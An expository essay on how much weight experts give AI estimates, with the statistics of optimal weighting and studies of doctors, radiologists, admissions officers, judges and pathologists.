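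Researchers who study advice-taking tend to start from the difference between random and informative numbers. A throw of dice carries no information about the answer, so people who see one can only err by moving too far toward it. They can also err by moving too little when the number is informative, and experiments on advice suggest that this is the more common error. A habit of moving toward numbers would therefore still serve an expert well, despite failing with dice, if most of the numbers she sees at work are informative.

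### The benchmark weight

How far the expert should move depends on how accurate she and the AI are. Suppose that an engineer and an AI system estimate the costs of the same large set of bridges. Assume that neither is biased, so that each one's errors average out to zero, and that their errors are independent, so that the engineer's being too high on one bridge tells us nothing about whether the AI is too high on it. Her final figure gives a weight w to the AI's estimate and 1 − w to her own. Her final error is then the same mixture of the two original errors:

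final error = (1 − w) × expert's error + w × AI's error

Statisticians usually measure the typical size of an error by its standard deviation, and the square of the standard deviation is the variance. For independent errors, the variances add up as follows:

variance of final error = (1 − w)² × expert's variance + w² × AI's variance

As w rises from zero, the expert's term shrinks and the AI's term grows. The total is lowest at the point where a slight further increase in w would take as much off one term as it adds to the other, which happens when (1 − w) × expert's variance = w × AI's variance. Solving for w gives the benchmark weight:

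benchmark weight = expert's variance ÷ (expert's variance + AI's variance)

Liu and Sinchaisri derive the same rule from Bayesian reasoning. Their decision maker starts with a bell-shaped belief about the quantity and treats each recommendation as a noisy measurement of it. She then weights every source, including her prior belief, in inverse proportion to its variance.

If the engineer's typical error is 20 million, her variance is 400. An AI with a typical error of 10 million has a variance of 100, so the benchmark weight is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. The weight falls to 0.5 if the AI's typical error is also 20 million, and to 0.2 if it is 40 million. The table gives her typical final error, in millions, under three policies.

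| AI's typical error | Benchmark weight | Final error at the benchmark weight | Final error at a weight of 0.4 | Final error if she copies the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 14.4 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 20 | 40 |

An observed weight of 0.4 on the AI's estimate is half what it should be if the AI's typical error is 10 million, and twice what it should be if that error is 40 million.

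Moving double the benchmark distance left the engineer with a typical error of 20 million, the same as without the AI. This holds in general because the variance rises equally on either side of the benchmark, so any weight between zero and twice the benchmark is better than ignoring the AI. If the AI is at least as accurate as the expert, the benchmark is 0.5 or more, and even copying the AI's estimate will not make her less accurate on average. The view is persuasive largely because an expert with a good model has to overreact badly before she would have done better without it.

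The result depends on the AI being unbiased. Suppose its estimates scatter by only 10 million but are 30 million too high on average. The benchmark weight on the AI's estimate then falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. An engineer who knew about the bias could subtract 30 million and return to a weight of 0.8. If she didn't know and still used 0.8, her typical error would be about 26 million, compared with 20 million for her own estimate alone.

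### When the expert and the AI make the same mistakes

Independent errors are rare in practice. An engineer and an AI system may both rely on the same past contracts, and both will come in too low when steel prices jump. The correlation between their errors measures this overlap. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. The benchmark becomes:

benchmark weight = (expert's variance − overlap) ÷ (expert's variance + AI's variance − 2 × overlap)

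overlap = correlation × expert's typical error × AI's typical error

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three benchmark weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The more accurate source gets more weight when errors are shared, because the other source then adds little information. The engineer should ignore an AI with a typical error of 40 million, even though its estimates would be useful to someone without one of her own. If she gives it a weight of 0.4, her typical error rises from 20 million to about 24 million.

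When she and the AI are equally accurate, the benchmark stays at 0.5 whatever the correlation, but she gains less from the second estimate as the correlation rises. Averaging cuts her typical error to about 17 million when the correlation is 0.5, compared with 14 million when the errors are independent. The benchmark can also exceed 1. If the AI's typical error is 10 million and the correlation is 0.6, the benchmark is about 1.08, so the best estimate lies slightly beyond the AI's figure. A weight of advice above 1 can therefore be correct, even though it looks like an overreaction.

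### Advice discounting

If a human adviser is drawn at random from the same population as the judge, the two are equally accurate on average. The right weight on the advice is then 0.5, which means moving halfway toward it, and researchers use this as a benchmark. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, say that people usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way, a shortfall known as advice discounting.

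People give more weight to advisers they have learned are good. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned from feedback how good their adviser was. They gave advice an average weight of 0.26 if the adviser was poor and 0.52 if the adviser was good. The paper also lists three explanations for why people discount advice: they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's, they are overconfident, and they stay too close to their first figure. The third is anchoring on one's own number, so anchoring can make an expert move too little toward an AI estimate as well as too much.

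Overconfidence is common among experts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and finds them overwhelmingly overconfident. If an expert thinks her typical error is 10 million but it is really 20 million, she will calculate a benchmark of 0.2 for an AI whose typical error is also 20 million. The correct benchmark is 0.5.

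### General practitioners and a cancer calculator

Most of the early evidence came from students answering questions that did not matter much to them. Pálfi and colleagues tested whether doctors would also discount advice on a serious question. They gave 157 British general practitioners 20 written cases of patients who might have colorectal cancer. For each case, the doctors estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease, gave a range around that estimate, and said how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw the risk calculated by QCancer, an established algorithm, and answered again. Doctors who wanted to keep their original answers had to retype them, so that no one would keep an answer just to save effort.

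The doctors' first estimates differed from the algorithm's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors then moved about 10 points toward it. Their average weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. However, they roughly split the difference, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, in only 12 percent of answers. They ignored the algorithm in 29 percent and adopted its figure in 27 percent. Doctors who gave narrower ranges around their first estimates moved less, which is sensible if narrower ranges go with smaller errors.

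Pálfi and colleagues still regard a weight of 0.54 as discounting because they think the best weight was close to 1. QCancer's developers derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients, and in a validation study it distinguished cancer patients from others about 90 percent of the time. Half the doctors read this information before they began, but it made no detectable difference to how far they moved toward QCancer's estimates.

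The claim that the best weight was close to 1 is plausible for these written cases, which contained only facts that QCancer uses. A doctor who meets a patient also sees how ill he looks and may have known him for years, and this information would lower the best weight. Because the patients were hypothetical, nobody could check whether the doctors' or the algorithm's estimates were more accurate.

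The doctors' decisions changed much less than their risk estimates. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), a separate analysis of the same experiment, reports that the doctors' inclination to refer changed 26 percent of the time, but their decisions switched entirely only 3 percent of the time. A large change in an estimate may therefore do little good or harm if the expert's original estimate was already well above or below the level at which she would act.

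Doctors and nurses also moved less than halfway toward a prognostic algorithm's estimates in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*. They gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.44 when estimating the probability that a patient would soon die.

### National security professionals

Logg and colleagues found heavier discounting among 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. The professionals and 301 members of the public guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events, including whether the United Kingdom would invoke Article 50, the formal step toward leaving the European Union, before July 2017. They then saw a number that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers.

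The professionals mostly moved their forecasts 15 to 30 percent of the way toward the numbers they were shown, whether those were labeled as an algorithm's or a human's. Members of the public moved further toward the algorithm's numbers, and their forecasts were more accurate than those of professionals who saw the same numbers. When the numbers were labeled as human, the two groups were about equally accurate. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance made their forecasts less accurate.

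That conclusion rests on three forecasts, and the quality of the advice varied widely. The advised probability was 20 percent that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla fell just short. It was 54 percent for the Article 50 question, and the event happened. It was only 12 percent that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and this happened on 29 December. On that question, someone who started at 50 percent and stayed there did better than someone who followed the advice.

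The "algorithm" was also just an average of forecasts that people had made in a public tournament. Such averages are often very good, but the professionals saw no record of this one's accuracy, and some caution toward an unexplained number is reasonable. The result is better evidence that these professionals were reluctant to change their estimates than that they would reject a system they had seen perform well.

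In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, members of the public gave a weight of only 0.34 to an algorithm that combined 314 people's guesses, compared with a benchmark of about 0.997. Errors that everyone shares do not lower this benchmark, because they affect a participant's own guess as much as the average.

### Radiologists who moved and did not improve

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports the most detailed test of the benchmark with experts. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and gave probabilities for various conditions. Each radiologist worked with and without AI probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many of these conditions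 have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have beaten 86 percent of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when its probability was in the uncertain middle range. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and harmed the performance of those who were confident that the patient was healthy.

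Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI would give such a score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. A perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's information (b) and her own reading (d), and counts only what the AI adds to that reading. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, d was close to 1 and b was smaller, so they gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves. In that model, they also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

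Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25. Taken alone, the AI's score has a likelihood ratio of 3. But the score mostly reflects the shadow she has already considered, so it adds a ratio of only 1.2. Her odds should rise to 0.3, a probability of 23 percent. If she treats the score as new evidence but gives it only half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 and reaches 30 percent, which is too high even though she discounted the score.

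This result complicates the claim that experts move too little. The harm to the radiologists' decisions comes from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not by itself have made those decisions worse, because the radiologists would still have gained part of the available benefit. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but could make the double counting worse.

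The systems in these experiments are old. The radiologists' AI dates from 2019, and QCancer is older. Better systems make smaller errors, so the benchmark weight on their estimates is higher. If an AI's typical error falls from 20 million to 10 million while the expert's stays at 20 million, a weight of 0.5, which was exactly right before, becomes much too low. A more recent test, the 2026 pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, broadly supports the view, since the experts became more accurate overall with the AI's help.

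### Forecasting with two AI advisers

An expert may now have one AI system from her employer and another on her phone. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a game in which 69 participants in a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In some rounds, participants saw estimates from an enterprise AI and a personal AI together. The researchers had written both estimates in advance.

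The fitted weights in the final forecasts were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. The weight on participants' own forecasts was also 0.35 in rounds with only the enterprise AI, so adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the enterprise AI's influence but not the participants' own.

Under the precision rule, adding a second independent source should reduce the weight on every other source. The fitted weights from the single-adviser rounds imply that participants who saw both AI numbers should have given their own forecasts a weight of only about 0.25. They gave them 0.35, which may mean that they discounted the AI numbers or that they reasonably suspected the two AI systems of making similar mistakes. The gap could also be chance, because the estimated weights are imprecise and the rounds used different tasks.

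Moving further toward the AI estimates would have made forecasts more accurate in this game. In one set of rounds where participants saw both AI numbers, their final forecasts missed by 30.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 1,000, while a plain average of the two numbers would have missed by 25.0. In other rounds, the researchers set the enterprise AI's number so that the average of the two was exactly right. Participants, who did not know this, missed by 24.9.

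However, the researchers decided how good the advice was. If the advice had been worse, the same adjustments would have made participants look gullible. The game is better evidence of how people divide weight among several sources than of whether they give real AI systems too little weight.

Some participants underused the AI by never looking at its estimate. In ten rounds they had to type a short code before a time limit to see the personal AI's number, and 20 of the 69 never saw it, though some had tried and run out of time. A weight of advice calculated only from people who saw the advice would not measure this underuse.

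### When the expert cannot tell which estimates are wrong

An expert needs to know the AI's typical error to calculate the benchmark weight, and a single figure for that error can be misleading. Suppose an AI's typical error is 10 million on nine bridges in ten and 60 million on the tenth, perhaps because it has seen few bridges of that kind. Its typical error over all the bridges is about 21 million. An engineer with a typical error of 20 million would calculate a benchmark of 0.47. Applying it to every bridge would reduce her typical error to about 15 million.

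By the usual measures she is using the AI correctly. But she should give it a weight of 0.8 on the nine ordinary bridges and 0.1 on the tenth. On the tenth bridge, using the AI raises her typical error from 20 million to about 30 million. If she could tell the two kinds of bridge apart, her overall typical error would fall to about 10 million. A defender of the distortion view can therefore accept every formula in this section and still worry about the tenth bridge, especially if it is the most expensive.

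Language models make it harder to tell the two kinds apart. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are. They often present fabricated claims as fluently and confidently as correct ones. An engineer who receives the figure of 700 million in a well-written paragraph may be unable to tell whether it is one of the nine cases or the tenth.

When people do not know how an AI's errors arise, it is unclear what a perfect reasoner would do. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to estimate from photographs the probability that people were over 21. Participants then saw an AI recommendation, such as "More likely Over 21", and could revise their answer. They changed their answers most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly certain of.

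Bayes' rule gives a different pattern for an AI of known accuracy. If the AI correctly classifies 80 percent of faces in each age group and its recommendation is "over 21", a person who thought this 50 percent likely should move to 80 percent, while a person who thought it 2 percent likely should move only to about 8 percent. Moving further from 2 percent may still be wise for someone who suspects that she was overconfident. Kovach and colleagues note that there is no single Bayesian answer without further assumptions about how the AI produces its recommendations. Their participants were members of the public who saw a recommendation in words, so experts who see a number may respond differently.

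Experts can do worse with an AI's help even when the AI has a good average record. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues first read about the AI's performance and saw 50 example cases with its output, and few of them thought it inaccurate. They still did worse with its help when its probabilities were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's answer. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial that the Radiological Society of North America publicised in a 2025 press release.

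## The view that professional settings blunt the pull

An engineer pricing a bridge at work has the AI's figure of 700 million, but she also has a soil survey, suppliers' quotes, colleagues who priced the last bridge, and a budget committee that will ask how she got her number. People in anchoring experiments usually have only a short description and a question. Some researchers who study algorithms in universities and courts suspect that this difference weakens the anchor's pull, because the other material narrows the range of figures a professional can defend and provides reasons to disagree with the AI, so any one number has only a small effect on the outcome.

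People who hold this view can accept the dice studies' findings about how lawyers judge cases on paper, but they expect the same kind of number to matter less in a working office. This is hard to test because a good model gives high scores to strong cases, which experts would favour anyway.

### Two scores for one applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study of admissions at a highly selective American university. In the 2021–22 cycle, the university gave its admissions officers a decile score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. A 10 meant that a model trained on past admissions decisions placed the applicant among the tenth of the pool most likely to get in. Officers saw the score alongside the rest of the file, which included recommendation letters that the model did not use. No score led to automatic admission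 or rejection.

Lee and colleagues built two models in the same way, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant from a past cycle, the first model ranked the admitted one higher about 87 percent of the time, and the second about 88 percent. Yet the models put 73.2 percent of the 19,545 new applicants in different deciles, on average two deciles apart. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose, with equal probability, which model's score the officers would see. The officers did not know which model the score came from.

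The coin toss isolates the effect of the score. Suppose one model gives an applicant a 4 and the other gives her a 7. Officers are equally likely to see either score, however good her essays are. Over thousands of applicants, those whose higher score appears in the file should be no stronger than those whose lower score appears, so any difference in admission rates beyond chance must come from the score. Inventing scores would have the same statistical advantage but would knowingly harm some applicants, whereas both scores here were defensible. Every file carried a score, so the comparison measures the effect of a higher score rather than the effect of having one at all.

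The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of them when the file showed the higher score and 4.0 percent when it showed the lower one. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. They argue that if officers had anchored strongly on the score, applicants whose files showed the higher one would have had a systematic advantage.

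However, one percentage point is not small when only 4 percent of applicants get in. A lucky coin toss would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a tenth on the best estimate, and by about a quarter at the upper end of the interval. The experiment rules out that officers simply followed the score, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to an applicant who lost the toss.

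### When the scores were far apart

If the number influences officers, a gap of five deciles should usually have a larger effect than a gap of one. The table compares admission rates at each gap. The differences are calculated from the rates that Lee and colleagues report, because their breakdown by gap shows the effect with the wrong sign wherever the first model's score was higher.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Admitted, lower score in file | Admitted, higher score in file | Difference in points |
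|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 |

The effect does not grow steadily with the gap. The higher score was associated with more admissions at gaps of two and three deciles, little difference at four, and far fewer admissions at five, though the last figure is based on only a dozen admitted applicants. Lee and colleagues interpret the fluctuations as noise.

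They may be right, but the table is not clear evidence of no effect either. Among applicants whose two scores were at least two deciles apart, officers admitted about 4.2 percent when they saw the higher score and 3.1 percent when they saw the lower one. That difference is more than twice its standard error. This grouping leaves out the one-decile gaps, where a pull would be hardest to see, but choosing a grouping after looking at the results can turn up patterns that are only luck. Data from another admissions cycle would be a fairer test. Lee and colleagues also checked the 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model and different scores from the two. Roughly one in ten of them got in, and the average effect was about half a point, well within the range of chance.

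Even if the true effect were zero, officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it real weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second would leave applicants exposed to errors that both models share. If both models wrongly gave someone a 2, it would not be possible to learn from the coin toss whether that score had caused a rejection.

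### A bail judge with and without a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond (a promise to return for trial) or to require cash. The Public Safety Assessment is a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and a recommendation if the case number was even, and nothing if it was odd.

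In preliminary data on 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it. Even without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every file, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area. In those cases the judge still tended to be harsher toward people with higher scores, and so must already have known much of what went into the scores.

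This trial compares decisions made with and without a score, which is a weaker test of the pull than the admissions experiment. If high scores made the judge harsher and low scores more lenient, the two effects could cancel out in the average. There are slight signs of something like this. With the printout, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 percent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72 percent. Imai and colleagues treat their evidence of a difference between the sexes as only suggestive. The score may also have influenced decisions that they did not count. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, notes that the judge could impose conditions such as monitoring or drug testing.

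Raji and Liu (2025) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. Only one judge took part, and that judge saw the scores in only half the cases. Someone who wants to treat all cases alike might largely ignore a score that is often missing. Suppose a judge's chance of following the tool is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which she sees it, and that following it every time would add 10 percentage points to her use of cash bail. A trial that shows her the tool in half her cases would measure an increase of 4 points, but showing it to her in every case would produce an increase of 6.

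Raji and Liu base their argument on a mathematical model and simulations, and they show that the error can go in the opposite direction if a judge tires of frequent high-risk warnings. Nobody knows which direction it took in Dane County. The objection about missing scores does not apply to the admissions experiment, because every file had a score.

### Altered scores in the laboratory

Two online experiments with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, illustrate how much the choice of comparison matters. In the first, members of the public read short profiles of 40 real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Those who also saw the program's score were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

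In the second experiment, all participants saw a score that the researchers had lowered by three points for one group and raised by three for the other, within a scale that ended at 10. Participants then rated the defendants' risk themselves, averaging 3.88 after the lowered scores and 5.96 after the raised ones. The average anchoring index was 0.57. The comparison of accuracy with and without a score had shown no sign of such a strong influence.

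Lee and colleagues also varied the number itself and found little effect. The professional setting may not be the reason, because their experiment differed from the online one in other ways. The online participants were not experts. The scores they saw were up to six points apart, while the admissions scores usually differed by one to three. They also gave a rating on much the same scale as the score, whereas the admissions officers had to accept or reject. Not every laboratory study finds a large effect, either. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite one in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

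### Sentences in Virginia and Maryland

In real courts, the lengths of prison sentences have varied with numbers in the case file. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores that Virginia introduced for sentencing in the early 2000s. If a nonviolent offender scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. They compared people just above and just below the cutoff, who should have been alike apart from the recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

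For sex offenders, a score above the first cutoff raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50 percent. Offenders who scored just above the cutoff received sentences about 34 percent longer than those who scored just below it.

Not all of this is anchoring. Virginia's judges may depart from the recommended range, but they have to justify it in writing, so a higher limit also lets them give a longer sentence without having to justify it. Prosecutors also see the scores while they negotiate guilty pleas. A professional setting can therefore strengthen a number's influence, and it can also change how the number is used. After Virginia introduced the sex-offender scores, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent on average, although the scores could only raise the recommended range. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges some protection from public anger over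 lenient sentences.

Judges in Virginia also used their freedom to disagree, following the recommendation to avoid jail or prison in only 44 percent of the cases that had one. Age was one reason. Being under 30 added 13 points to a nonviolent offender's score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous spells in jail or prison as an adult. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, and judges spared defendants under 23 more often than older ones with the same score and the same recommended sentence. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such departures as a sign that judges had aims other than the algorithm's.

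The scores lost influence over time. Judges followed 45 to 50 percent of the recommendations for leniency in the early years and 35 to 40 percent later. The jump in sentence length at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it could have been due to chance. One Virginia judge, asked about the scores, replied, "I also don't go to psychics." The Intercept (2020) reported a similar decline in Kentucky, where more than half of the initial effect of risk scores on judges had disappeared by the start of 2016. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the scores and found them unhelpful. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the same decline for a tool that experts find useful.

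Court staff in Maryland use a worksheet to calculate recommended sentences, and about ten percent of the recommendations contained calculation errors. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) used these errors to test whether the recommendations influenced judges independently of the facts of the case. They found no evidence of such influence for property crimes, perhaps because judges see so many of them. Judges responded more to the recommendations, including the wrong ones, for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. The study also found tentative signs that parole boards later undid some of the recommendations' influence.

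The Maryland evidence supports the view for routine work and suggests that a later reviewer can catch part of an error. It also suggests that the protection is weakest in unusual cases, where an engineer would most want an AI estimate.

### Decisions and written estimates

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Most of these tools are simple statistical formulas with limited accuracy. When comparing a person who later missed court or reoffended with one who did not, the pretrial tools in one review rated the first as riskier between 64 and 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A judge who has the whole file should probably give such a score little weight. The small effect may therefore mean that judges gave weak tools roughly the weight they deserved, and a more accurate system could influence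 judges more in the same courtroom.

The admissions result is also limited by its yes-or-no outcome, which makes a pull much harder to see. An officer might raise her private estimate of an applicant's chances from 10 to 30 percent after seeing an 8, and still reject him. The general practitioners with the cancer calculator likewise changed their risk estimates much more than their referrals. An engineer's estimate, by contrast, goes directly into the budget, so if the AI's figure moves her from 400 million to 520 million, the budget rises by 120 million. The type of outcome cannot explain everything, since Virginia's recommendations changed who went to jail or prison, which is also a yes-or-no outcome.

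The admissions score also measured something different from what the officers were judging. It predicted, on a scale of only ten steps, what the university would have decided in earlier years, and nobody asked the officers to produce a decile. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. In laboratory studies, anchors have less influence when they measure a different quantity from the one being estimated. Lee and colleagues warn that scores more closely tied to the decision could have more influence.

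When an AI estimates a cost or a probability, it gives the expert a direct answer to her question, in the units she will use. The pathologists saw this kind of estimate, and it appeared to influence them strongly.

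## Whether the AI estimate adds information or error

In a 2026 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts were more accurate on average with the AI's estimates, but they also made some mistakes they had avoided when working alone. It is hard to tell whether they gave the estimates too much weight.

### Tumour cells in 20 images

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, it needs to know what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. This is hard, partly because they must judge the number of tumour cells rather than the area they cover, and cells differ greatly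 in size.

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member. Just over half had more than 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with the AI's help. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues used estimates from a working image-analysis program rather than invented ones. The program marked the cells it detected and calculated the percentage from them. They had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, but most of the test images came from two other collections. It was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially overestimated or underestimated the percentage on the rest, as programs often do with unfamiliar material.

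The table gives the experts' average error in percentage points. The last two columns come from regressions that predict an expert's final estimate from her first estimate and the AI's.

| Condition | Error alone | Error with AI | Coefficient on own first estimate | Coefficient on AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.55 | 11.74 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 15.29 | 12.23 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

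With the AI, the experts' average error fell by 13 percent when they had no time limit and by 20 percent when they had one. Across all the images, the coefficients for predicting the final estimate were 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. For two images with the same first estimate, an AI estimate 10 points higher typically went with a final estimate 4.4 points higher.

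The coefficient on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the time limit. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure strengthens anchoring. Their normalised measure of reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

But a sensible expert would also have moved further toward the AI's estimate when rushed, because the time limit made the experts' unaided estimates worse and didn't change the AI's. If the AI's typical error equalled the experts' typical error without a time limit, and the two sets of errors were independent, the benchmark weight on the AI would be 0.50 without the limit and 0.56 with it. That increase is nearly as large as the one in the experiment.

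### Help and harm at the clinical threshold

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. To measure it, Rosbach and colleagues looked for estimates that crossed the 25 percent threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert moved from the opposite side of the threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in the other 38.

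Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones even though the experts' average error fell. This can happen because an estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross the threshold in the wrong direction. Suppose 22 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert first estimates 14 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent, and settles on 27 percent. Her error has fallen from 8 points to 5, but she now wrongly considers the sample good enough for sequencing.

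The difference between 38 and 29 could also easily be due to chance. Even if it is real, it may only mean that most first estimates were already on the correct side of the threshold, so the AI estimates could make more of them wrong than right.

Harmful reversals occurred 19 times under the time limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, the final estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. With so few cases and such varied errors, the difference in average error could also be due to chance.

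### What the experts might have done without the AI

The coefficient of 0.44 may not reflect only the AI's influence, because experts who never saw the AI's estimates could also have produced a positive coefficient. If an expert first gave two images the same estimate and the AI's figure is higher for one of them, that image probably does contain a higher percentage of tumour cells. The expert would therefore tend to give it a higher estimate on a second look, even without seeing the AI's figure.

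A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across the images, and the experts and the AI make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. The experts judge every image twice without seeing the AI's estimates. The coefficients depend on how much of the experts' error recurs in the second judgment. An expert who consistently overestimates a certain kind of tissue will repeat her error, while one who is guessing will make a new one.

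| Share of the experts' error variance that recurs | Coefficient on own first estimate | Coefficient on AI estimate nobody saw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| All | 1 | 0 |

If none of the error recurs, the regression gives the AI a coefficient of 0.42 even though the AI had no influence. That extreme is unlikely, because people tend to repeat some of their mistakes. The fall in average error also suggests that the AI did influence the experts in the real experiment. But without a group that repeated the task unaided, we can't tell how much of the 0.44 to subtract. Such a group would also have shown whether practice helped, which matters because the round with the AI always came second.

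An appendix to the paper analyzes good and bad advice separately. The coefficient for the AI's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave bad advice less weight but could not disregard it.

This comparison probably makes the experts look better at recognising bad advice than they were. The AI was more likely to be closer to the truth than they were on images where their first estimates were unusually poor. On a second look at those images, they would tend to do better and so move toward the AI's figures even without seeing them. They would have less reason to move where their first estimates were unusually good, and on those images the AI was more likely to be further from the truth.

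Even if the AI's bad estimates did pull the experts' judgments toward them, that would not prove the experts were biased, because they did not know the true percentages and could not separate good estimates from bad ones as the researchers did afterwards. But the program's cell markings let them check its work, and a pathologist who saw that it had labelled healthy cells as tumour cells had good reason to give its estimate less weight.

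### An experiment that could separate information from error

A better experiment would randomise the AI's estimate. Researchers could add 10 points to it for half the experts judging an image and subtract 10 points for the other half. If the two groups' average estimates differed by 8 points, the pull would be 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. Using two equally accurate programs, as the admissions study did, would avoid deliberately making the AI's estimates worse.

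A third group would repeat the task without the AI, which would show how much estimates change on a second look. A fourth group would see the same numbers as the first two but learn, truthfully, that a computer had assigned them at random to different images. Any movement toward those numbers would be an error. If the pull was 0.4 for the AI's estimates and 0.1 for the random numbers, most of the pull toward the AI's estimates would depend on the experts' belief that they were informative.

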